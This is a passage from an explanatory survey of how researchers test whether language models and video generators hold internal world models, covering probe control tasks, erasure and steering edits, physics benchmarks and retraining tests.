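Researchers who studied grammar in language models met a related problem early on. Their probes could label words with parts of speech almost perfectly, and it was unclear how much of that success was due to the network and how much to the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, one of 45, and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them. The gap between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones is its *selectivity*. These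 are the results for ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good if we ignore how much the large one can memorise. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

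The method assumes that success on random tags comes from the probe alone, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. A representation that makes it easy to identify each word also makes it easier to memorise a tag for each word, so the network contributes to the control score too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number is higher for a probe that memorises a lot.

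Other studies have adapted the idea to different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns the same random label to every activation from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so the control measures how much a probe could gain by detecting the position. A researcher could test depth probes on pictures in the same way, by assigning each place in the frame a fixed random depth and checking how well the probe learns it.

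According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes a property. But control tasks don't test whether the model uses what it encodes, so the board in the two-part network would also show high selectivity.

### Erasing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until a classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

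| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Words right before | After erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT seems to use parts of speech. But erasing phrase boundaries did no harm, even though a probe could find them well above chance. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance to the model. In the row on grammatical role, erasure deleted 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage, which is why the random control matters.

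The result for phrase boundaries is a little weaker than it looks. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.5%. Elazar and colleagues also point out that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries, because the edit came at the end of the network.

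Many later studies deleted only the single direction that a probe had found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually removes no information. Suppose a network stores the same yes-or-no value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can still read *y* from the second. The deletion ruins the output if later layers use the first copy and has no effect if they use the second, so the result doesn't show whether the network needed the information.

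In small models trained to track a state, new probes recovered the original accuracy after such deletions in nearly every case. Full erasure, by contrast, reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by under 3%. Jiang's control takes only one more probe, but it covers only linear information, and a nonlinear copy could survive the full erasure too.

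### Three kinds of edit

| Edit | Method | What a success shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient edit | Change the activations in small steps until a probe gives a chosen reading | Later layers respond to something that the edit changed | Many different changes satisfy the probe, and some may act on the output by another route |
| Fixed direction | Add the same vector on every input | This vector can push the output a certain way | The vector may carry the answer itself, or be much larger than any natural change |
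| Erasure | Delete every direction from which a linear probe can predict the property | The output depended on something in those directions | Correlated features may go too, and nonlinear copies may stay |

The board edits in Othello-GPT and the depth edits in Stable Diffusion are gradient edits, which use a probe's gradient to change the network's activations. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) uses an early version of the method and notes its resemblance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture that make a classifier give a wrong answer. If an edit changes the probe's reading but not the network's output, the probe may have been computing the property itself.

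An edit might bias the output towards a particular answer without changing any internal state. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) devised a good test for telling these effects apart. They fine-tuned a language model to write down a state after each move in a series. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They flipped that bit in the activations, left the written text unchanged, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited state. In two versions of the task it did so 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

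Then they kept the edit and changed the next move. The answer changed with the move, and the right answer was more frequent than the answer for the other move by 57 and 68 percentage points. An edit that simply injected an answer would have produced the same answer again.

Ordinary steering did much worse on a related test. Shih and colleagues built vectors that made one model, Qwen, put verbs in the past tense and another, Llama, translate into Spanish. These vectors worked, but they were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as large as the typical natural change at that layer. At natural size they had little effect.

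The Othello edits come close to passing the move-swap test, because the moves that become legal when one disc changes colour depend on all the discs around it. The Stable Diffusion edits are less convincing. A shifted outline nearly describes the finished picture, so an edit that only set where later layers draw the object would have passed.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common ways of editing a network's activations often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also switch on pathways that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had demonstrated in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* a case where an edit seemed to change a feature but worked through such a pathway.

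*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often an edit to a model's activations works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models, where they did nothing on any of the test prompts. They then applied distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to copy from one run into another so that the output changes as desired. When the planted pathways caused visibly unusual activity in single units, 81–100% of DAS's successes on a task about "he" and "she" came mostly through those pathways. The distance between the edited activations and natural ones did not reveal which successes these were. A better check was to hold all later units to the range they have in natural runs and measure how much of the effect disappeared, but it often missed pathways that kept every unit within its normal range.

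Planted pathways are a worst case. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range activity. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successful edits made with one restricted kind of DAS on subject–verb agreement depended on it.

Othello-GPT's results on boards that legal play cannot reach suggest that editing its activations does more than switch on a dormant pathway. The edits must produce activations unlike those the network normally has, but a dormant pathway would be very unlikely to give the right legal moves on a thousand different boards.

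A trained edit can also exaggerate an effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) took the last activations a small language model computes before its answer and copied them from a run on one film review into a run on a review of the opposite kind. Copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as swapping the reviews, but copying only a direction found by DAS moved the answer three times as far. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up, so if the DAS direction contributes 3 and the whole vector contributes 1, the rest of the vector must contribute about −2. Most of the excess disappeared when DAS was trained to match the natural effect instead of producing the largest one. A bigger effect is therefore not better evidence, and copying the whole vector provides a reference that involves no training.

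Editing one feature may also change a correlated one. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", an edit meant to make "boy" plural might also alter how BERT represents "keys". *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with separate probes, trained on different sentences from the probes that guide the edit. These measure how fully the edit changed its target and how little it changed everything else. No method did well on both measures at every layer. Gradient edits were more reliable in the early and middle layers, linear edits were more reliable in the later layers, and erasure was the least reliable overall. As another control for erasure, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true labels back and retrained its output stage. Its accuracy recovered for parts of speech but not fully for grammatical role.

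### Gravity and rolling balls in video generators

Kneifl and colleagues applied several of these standards to video generators. They used a physics simulator to make 200 videos each of a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball in flight under gravity that varied from video to video. The simulator gives the exact speed, direction, momentum and gravity, so the labels don't depend on a depth estimator or other network.

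They tested three generators: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. To get activations for the probes, they added noise to each simulated video's latent and ran the denoiser once, with the clean first frame and an empty prompt. Each linear probe took as input the average activation in a small disc around the ball, which covered 1–2% of the tokens. The baseline was the same kind of probe, but it used the noised latent and the first frame instead of activations, averaged over the same disc. With equal amounts of signal and noise, the probes predicted gravity with an R² of 0.92 for Wan, 0.90 for CogVideoX and 0.61 for Open-Sora, which was 0.31–0.69 above the baseline. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about zero.

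Gravity is an acceleration, so no single frame shows it. A probe on one original video frame did no better than chance. A probe on one frame of the clean latent, which compresses several video frames, reached an R² of only 0.07–0.12, but a probe on the network's activations for a single latent frame reached 0.41–0.81. The network had combined information from several frames and stored the result at the ball's position, where a weighted sum of the activations can recover it.

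The results under the heaviest noise need more caution. The baseline found nothing at that noise level, but the activations still revealed the rolling ball's speed and direction. Kneifl and colleagues take this as evidence that the network constructs the motion early. But the disc follows the ball's true path, so activations that encode their own position in the frame could reveal the direction. At a lower noise level, a disc on the mirror image of that path retained some information about direction. Gravity seems less susceptible to this problem.

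The researchers next tested the probes on new scenes, in which they changed the floor, replaced the ball with a can, moved the camera to the side, or used five colliding balls instead of two. They kept each probe's direction and refitted only its scale and offset, using ten videos from the new scene. Without this refitting, 26 of 57 scores were negative, although the predictions still rose and fell with the true values (median correlation 0.90).

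Finally, they took 52 starting noises from which each generator made a ball roll left, and steered the activations in one layer towards "right" during the first quarter of the denoising steps. For comparison, they also steered towards "left" and, separately, asked for a rightward roll in the prompt.

| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R², original scene | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
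| Median R², new scenes, after adjustment | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Balls that roll right after a rightward push | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Balls that roll right after a rightward prompt | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Balls that roll right after a leftward push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Balls still clearly rolling left after a leftward push | 77% | 50% | 33% |

On familiar scenes, Open-Sora's probes scored not far behind those of the other two models, but they mostly failed in new scenes, and Open-Sora was also the hardest of the three to steer. A good probe score on familiar scenes therefore doesn't show that a network represents motion in a general way. The probes' failure in new scenes is a firmer result than the steering difference, because Open-Sora's steering score is only about two videos below CogVideoX's.

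The rightward push clearly affects motion in a way the leftward push doesn't. But in two thirds of Open-Sora's videos, a ball that was already rolling left no longer clearly did so after a leftward push (last row), so the pushes often spoil the motion. A random push of the same size would have been a useful extra control.

It's also unclear whether the push changes a representation of *direction*. The probes that transferred to new scenes used an average over the disc, but pushes based on averaged activations didn't steer, because weak ones did nothing and strong ones ruined the video. The pushes that worked came from a different probe, with separate weights for every place and moment in the video. Such a push could specify that the ball should be further right in later frames, which is closer to setting the ball's positions directly than to changing a velocity.

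Kneifl and colleagues managed to steer only one property, direction. They had too few videos to train good position-by-position probes for the others. They ran neither a steering test nor a transfer test for gravity, their most impressive probing result.

### Above, below and behind in a language model

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied how a small Llama model represents sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified almost perfectly which of six spatial relations a sentence described. This is weak evidence of a world model, because the sentence itself names the relation.

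The direction for "above and right" was much closer to the sum of the directions for "above" and "right" after projection onto a few main components. The cosine similarity was 0.99 after projection, compared with 0.39 in the full activations.

Tehenan and colleagues asked the model where the object was and, just before it answered, added the direction for a relation to its activations. They counted the intervention as a success if the answer contained the word for that relation.

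| Relation | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above, below, left | 100 each |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall rate was 74.3%. They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but that can't explain "behind", which is a single word and did far worse.

They conclude that the model uses its spatial representation. But a vector that just made the word "above" more likely would score equally well, and they report no comparison with random directions. A researcher could easily add a version of the move-swap test by asking, after the edit, which object is higher, or which one would get wet if the cup leaked. If the edit changed an internal layout, the answers should match the new layout even though none of them contains the word "above".

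### Which field is stricter

Language research has better tests of whether a model uses what a probe can read. It produced the erasure studies, the move-swap test, the whole-state reference and the checks for hidden pathways, and none of the studies of image and video generators discussed so far applies the full set. These are specialists' standards, however, and work on world models in language doesn't always meet them. For example, the experiment on spatial words has no random-direction control and no test that distinguishes a state from an answer.

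The video work is now stricter about what a probe's score means than most of the comparable work on language. Kneifl and colleagues compare every score with a baseline from the noised input, take exact labels from a simulator, and test whether a probe still works when the scene changes. The map of places in Llama-2 had no comparable baseline until Barenholtz supplied one nearly three years later. Kneifl and colleagues also compare their edit with a plain request in the prompt, a sensible way to judge whether steering achieves anything unusual.

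Othello-GPT still has the best combination of exact labels and successful edits. A video experiment could match it by increasing the ball's speed in the model's internal representation and then varying what lies ahead. The ball should bounce sooner if there is a wall in its path and land further away if there is a gap in the floor.

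## What outputs and small-sample retraining reveal

Probes and edits require access to a network's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models, so they have to judge from outputs. They can't safely infer a world model from good outputs or the lack of one from bad outputs, though they usually argue one or the other. Some researchers have therefore retrained a network on a little data for a new task to see how it generalises.

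### A perfect player with no board

The tic-tac-toe table that Li and colleagues discuss shows why good outputs aren't enough to prove that a program has a world model. There are 294,778 sequences of moves after which a game is still going. A program that stored each one with its legal moves and a best reply would never break a rule or lose. But these sequences lead to only 4,520 different boards, and the program would store none of them. The table would have unrelated entries for "centre, top left, right" and "right, top left, centre", even though both produce the same position.

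No test of outputs can show that this program lacks an internal board. It passes even the compression and distinction tests from the taxi study, because those compare only the continuations that a model accepts. Teaching it something new would reveal the difference. Suppose someone adds a note to the first entry that this position is worth five points. A player with an internal board would then assign five points to the second sequence too, but the table would not.

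Such a table is possible only because the game is tiny. Othello-GPT can't be a table of this kind, because it predicts legal moves in games it has never encountered. Good outputs are evidence of a world model to the extent that they cover new cases and would be hard to produce without one. Even then, the world model may be made of inconsistent pieces, as in the taxi network, which gives valid routes without a consistent street map.

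In *Thinking in Video*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in video generators. They tested whether each generator could answer questions about a scene and, separately, whether it could generate what happens next. Open-source generators produced plausible motion but scored near zero on the questions. Their low scores are weak evidence that they lack a world model, because the generators, like Othello-GPT, were never trained to answer questions.

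### Realistic videos with inaccurate physics

The main evidence that good-looking videos can have bad physics comes from Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Motamed, Culp and colleagues, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Each was filmed twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives the first three seconds, or just the last frame of them, usually with a written description, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

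A program marks where pixels change in the generated video and in the real one. Three of the four measures compare these marked regions. The first compares where motion happens, the second where and when it happens, and the third where and how much. Each divides the overlap between the two regions by their union. If a real ball crosses 100 small squares of the frame, and the generated ball crosses 60 of them and 40 others, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. The fourth measure is the squared difference between the two videos' pixels.

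Two real takes of the same experiment don't match perfectly, so the overlap between them counts as 100%. If they overlap by 0.8, the generated ball's overlap of 0.43 scores 0.43/0.8, or 54%. The overall score averages the three overlap ratios and subtracts any pixel error beyond the error between the two real takes.

The best of the eight model versions in the original study scored 29.5%. Motamed and colleagues concluded that physical understanding was severely limited and unrelated to visual realism. With only eight model versions, however, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate link between physical understanding and realism. Still, the low scores of realistic generators show that realism doesn't guarantee accurate physics.

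Later models have improved only modestly. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones. With the original scoring formula and better prompts, Grok Imagine Video scored 34.8, Sora 2 scored 25.3 and P-Video scored 23.7. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), which uses automatically generated questions to check a video's objects, actions and physics separately, also found weaknesses in video models' physics. Veo 3 scored 0.98 on objects but 0.68 on physics, Sora 2 scored 0.95 and 0.69, and the open model Wan 2.1 scored 0.86 and 0.46.

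The audit by Rädsch and colleagues gives several reasons why these scores do not show that the generators lack a world model. They found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but did not give the ball's speed, which a generator cannot infer from a single frame. In 59 videos, some of the motion that counted towards the score was unrelated to the experiment. Scores also fell when the generator moved the camera, because camera movement changes pixels across the frame even if every object moves correctly.

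Better prompts raised the scores of every model except Wan 2.2, and Sora 2 gained the most, largely because its camera moved less. After all the corrections, Wan 2.2 dropped from first place to third and P-Video from fourth to last. Two members of the original Physics-IQ team advised on the audit.

Bad outputs probably sometimes reflect a gap inside the network. Kneifl and colleagues found that linear probes could predict a rolling ball's speed from three video generators with an R² of at least 0.91. For the angle at which two balls approach each other, R² was only 0.54, 0.33 and 0.03. A generator that doesn't represent this angle would have trouble getting collisions right. But researchers need a probe to find such a gap, because a bad collision looks the same whatever its cause.

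### Running real videos backward

To test the second inference directly, researchers need to know whether a generator represents physical facts that its videos get wrong. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for such knowledge in the open generators Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. They used pairs of benchmark videos, one physically possible and one impossible. In an impossible video, an object might vanish behind a screen or pass through something solid.

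A generator normally starts from noise, so it has no internal record of how it would have made an existing video. The researchers approximated one by running the generator in reverse. They encoded a video as a clean latent and then took 100 small steps back towards noise:

*z*ₖ = *z*ₖ₊₁ − Δ*t* · *v*(*z*ₖ₊₁, *t*ₖ₊₁).

Here *z*ₖ₊₁ is the current latent, *v* is the velocity the network outputs for it, and Δ*t* is the step size. An exact reversal would need the velocity at *z*ₖ, which isn't known yet, but the error from using *v* instead shrinks as the steps get smaller. Running the generator forward again from the recovered noise reproduces the original video with minor flaws.

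Esmati and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole video at every layer and step, then trained a linear probe to classify the video as possible or impossible. With the video halfway to noise, the probes on Wan averaged 81.27% accuracy, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict missing parts of videos in its own internal representation, and many researchers expected that kind of training to be better for learning physics. All three generators beat all four non-generating networks in the comparison.

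Linear probes on the clean latent did no better than chance. The researchers infer that the denoiser itself builds the physical signal, but Ghorbani's nonlinear analysis of Wan's latents makes that doubtful.

The probes' success could also be explained without physics. Impossible videos are also unusual, and a network could detect that something is unfamiliar without representing where the object should be. Another experiment is less open to this objection because it tested for a physical quantity in the scene rather than a judgement about the scene. Using simulated videos of a ball in flight, Esmati and colleagues predicted the ball's starting speed with an R² of 0.88 from Wan and at least 0.99 from the other two. Still, the ball's motion is visible in the video, and they don't report how well a probe on the latent would do.

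The study weakens the argument that a generator with bad outputs has no world model. A perfect counterexample, though, would be a generator that produces an impossible event while a probe on the same run correctly decodes where the object should be. In this study, the network processes finished videos, and recognising that a video is wrong may be easier than generating a correct one.

### Readable layers and influential layers

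Esmati and colleagues also tested which layers matter for generation by adding random noise to the output of one layer at a time while the generator made a video. They then ran the new video backward and checked how much less plausible the probes rated it.

The layers where plausibility was easiest to read differed from those where damage did the most harm. In Wan, probing worked best at layer 22 of 30, but noise did the most harm in the first nine layers. CogVideoX was also most sensitive near the start, and LTX at both ends. Probe scores may therefore be a poor guide to which layer to edit.

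It is weaker evidence about which layers represent physics. Every later layer depends on the early ones, so noise in the early layers would degrade almost any property of a video. Esmati and colleagues don't report a comparison with a non-physical property, such as colour, which would show whether the early layers have a special role in physics.

Most surprisingly, probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57% when they used 20 backward steps instead of 100, even though the recovered noise still reproduced the video fairly well. They conclude that the physical signal belongs to the exact path from noise to video. That can't be true of physical information in general, because Kneifl and colleagues still decoded gravity well after simply adding random noise to their videos, which takes the network off this path. A more modest conclusion is that larger steps introduce errors that obscure a faint signal.

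### A different ranking

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared the same kinds of network on two benchmarks and judged generators less favourably. In IntPhys2, a scene counts as correct only if both physically possible clips score above both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. In Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), the probe must classify both videos in a nearly identical pair correctly. The table gives the percentage correct at each network's best layer. An attentive probe is a small network that can compare different moments and places in the video.

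| Network | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video (generator) | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

V-JEPA ranks first only on MVP with attentive probes. With the same probes on IntPhys2, VideoMAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, ranks first. With linear probes, the generator ranks first on MVP and near the top on IntPhys2. Esmati and colleagues used only linear probes and found generators and other networks about level on IntPhys2, at 55–68% per video. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their headlines do.

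The choice of benchmark explains little of the remaining difference on MVP, since more than half of MVP's pairs come from InfLevel, one of the two benchmarks behind the 81.27% figure. How each team summarised the layers may matter more. Esmati and colleagues averaged over all layers, which favours a network whose signal is spread across them, while Punzo and colleagues used the best single layer. Punzo's team also used a different version of LTX and only 16 frames per clip.

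Small differences in the IntPhys2 columns mean nothing, because the test set has 51 scenes and each is worth about two points. Punzo and colleagues included a control that the other study lacks, shuffling the frames of each clip to destroy the motion but keep every image. On MVP, the attentive probe's score fell by 14 points for V-JEPA 2.1 and by 49 for LTX. On IntPhys2, the score for V-JEPA 2.1 didn't fall, so it can't depend on the order of events. However, an attentive probe can compute some of the motion itself, and Punzo and colleagues didn't run one on an untrained network.

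Both studies find that a video generator contains more information about physical plausibility than its videos suggest, but they don't settle which kind of training teaches more physics.

### Good orbits and a nonsensical law

Retraining offers a way to detect the tic-tac-toe table. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method called an *inductive bias probe*. They make up a small set of labels that depend only on the state of the world, tune a copy of a trained network on them, and repeat this with many sets of labels. If the network organises its inputs by state, two inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

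Their main example is a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict planetary positions. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the network on 100 examples each, using a different weighted sum of these quantities as the label for each copy. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

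They then asked for the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After tuning on 1% of the force vectors in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. After tuning on force magnitudes from thousands of other systems, its predictions went into a program that searches for a formula to fit them. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. A simple method that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

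This is a striking failure, but part of the task was impossible. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could compute the size of the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled points from each test system. They got stronger evidence by repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both move noticeably. The result was still a wrong law, *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

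A network can also predict orbits without using forces. Kepler described planetary motion with ellipses decades before Newton explained it, and the simulator that produced the training data solved Kepler's equation. A network that had learned Kepler's geometry perfectly would predict every position but wouldn't necessarily generalise well about forces.

A model can also fail to apply a law it knows. In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a planet's positions and ten force values, and had to fill in the remaining values without being told what the values represented. They mostly did badly. All three could state Newton's law if asked, so the test measured whether they recognised when to use it.

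The results for Othello are mixed. The table compares a transformer trained on moves with an untrained one, after Vafa and colleagues tuned both on the same new tasks. In the first two rows, each board has a random label, and a perfect score is 1.

| New task | Untrained | Trained on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for the same board | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different predictions for different boards | 0.84 | 0.62 |
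| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |

Training on moves didn't help with random labels, but it helped a lot with ordinary questions about the board. Vafa and colleagues think the network groups together boards that have the same legal moves, and its predictions were more alike for such boards. Alternatively, it may represent boards square by square. It would then treat two boards that differ by one disc as nearly the same, which would help with counting discs but hurt with random labels, since these are unrelated to how similar the boards are. A low score in the second row therefore isn't clear evidence that the network fails to represent the board.

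### Depth maps from 7,500 synthetic clips

Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used the same basic method, tuning on a new task, but came to the opposite conclusion. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, they turned the video generator Wan 2.1 into GenCeption, a system that analyses videos. GenCeption takes the clean latent of a video and a prompt that names the task, and in a single pass it outputs a result, such as a depth map, as an ordinary picture.

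Most of the tuning data came from 7,500 computer-generated clips of people, for which the rendering software supplies exact depth. The table shows the average error on three other datasets, as a fraction of the true depth.

| Network | Training videos with depth labels | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, 0.6 billion parameters | 7,500 | 0.281 |
| VideoMAE V2, 1 billion | 7,500 | 0.154 |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion | 7,500 | 0.122 |
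| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | 7,500 | 0.093 |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | 8,080 | 0.071 |
| Depth Anything 3, a specialist | 1.23 million | 0.096 |
| VGGT-Ω, a specialist | about 3 million | 0.067 |

GenCeption also matched specialist models at separating a person from the background. It beat Meta's SAM 3 at finding an object from a written description, but its training for that task included real videos, some from the same dataset as one of the two tests.

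The tuning clips alone probably don't explain the depth result. A copy of the network with random weights learned almost nothing from the same clips, and performance improved as the researchers kept more of the trained layers. The tuned network also worked on animals and robots, although the tuning clips showed people. On street scenes filmed from a car, the 14-billion-parameter version had an error of 0.060 after tuning only on the clips of people, compared with 0.059 for Depth Anything 3.

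Wang and colleagues take this as strong evidence of a universal "world model" inside video generators. It does support one in the map sense, at least for depth, which is consistent with the probes that Huang and colleagues ran on an untuned Wan. But it provides little evidence about simulation, because the team doesn't ask Wan to predict how the world will behave, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind argues video generators already contain the world models* points out. *VG3R* (2026) also cites similar success with a generator that produces only still images.

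### Did the tuning teach or reveal?

The two verdicts differ mainly because the tests measure different things. A depth map describes the current state of a scene, and a generator has to get depth roughly right in every frame to make a convincing video. A force law has to hold across systems with different masses and distances, and a network can predict positions well without one. Wan might fail a force test as badly as the orbit network did, and the orbit network might do well if tested only on a planet's distance from its sun.

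The acceptable error also differs. An average error of 7% makes GenCeption one of the best depth systems available, but the same error in a set of predicted forces could lead a formula-finding program to the wrong law.

The amount of tuning data also differs. In the orbit network's state test, "little data" means 100 numbers. GenCeption's 7,500 clips contain about 900,000 frames, each with a depth value for every pixel. At the resolution GenCeption works at, that is more than 300 billion numbers, enough to teach a network a lot. *VG3R* describes a milder version of the same problem, in which a video generator used this way already captures depth and camera motion, but not in the form that 3D reconstruction needs. Further training can convert information that is already there, add information that isn't, or do both.

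The minimum control is an untrained copy of the network, tuned on the same examples. GenCeption includes one, but the force experiment doesn't, so we can't tell whether learning to predict orbits helped with forces a little or not at all. Even this control can only show that the earlier training was useful, which might be because it supplied good general features, such as outlines and textures, from which depth is quick to learn.

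To rule that out, researchers could adapt Hewitt and Liang's random tags and tune a second copy of the trained generator on a false target. For example, they could give each kind of object a fixed, random distance, so that every chair is two metres away and every lamp is seven. The network would still need to find the objects and their outlines, but representing real depth would not help. If the trained generator needed far fewer clips to learn true depth than false depth, and the untrained copy did not, the best explanation would be that the generator already represented depth.

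The two experiments would be comparable if they used the same design. Researchers could tune both networks to predict a current state and a law, using the same number of labels for each, and include an untrained copy and a false target in every case. For the orbit network, the state could be the distance to the sun, and the false law could be a force that grows with distance. For the video generator, they could use simulated collisions, tune it to predict each ball's speed and then the force between the balls, and test it on masses outside the training range.
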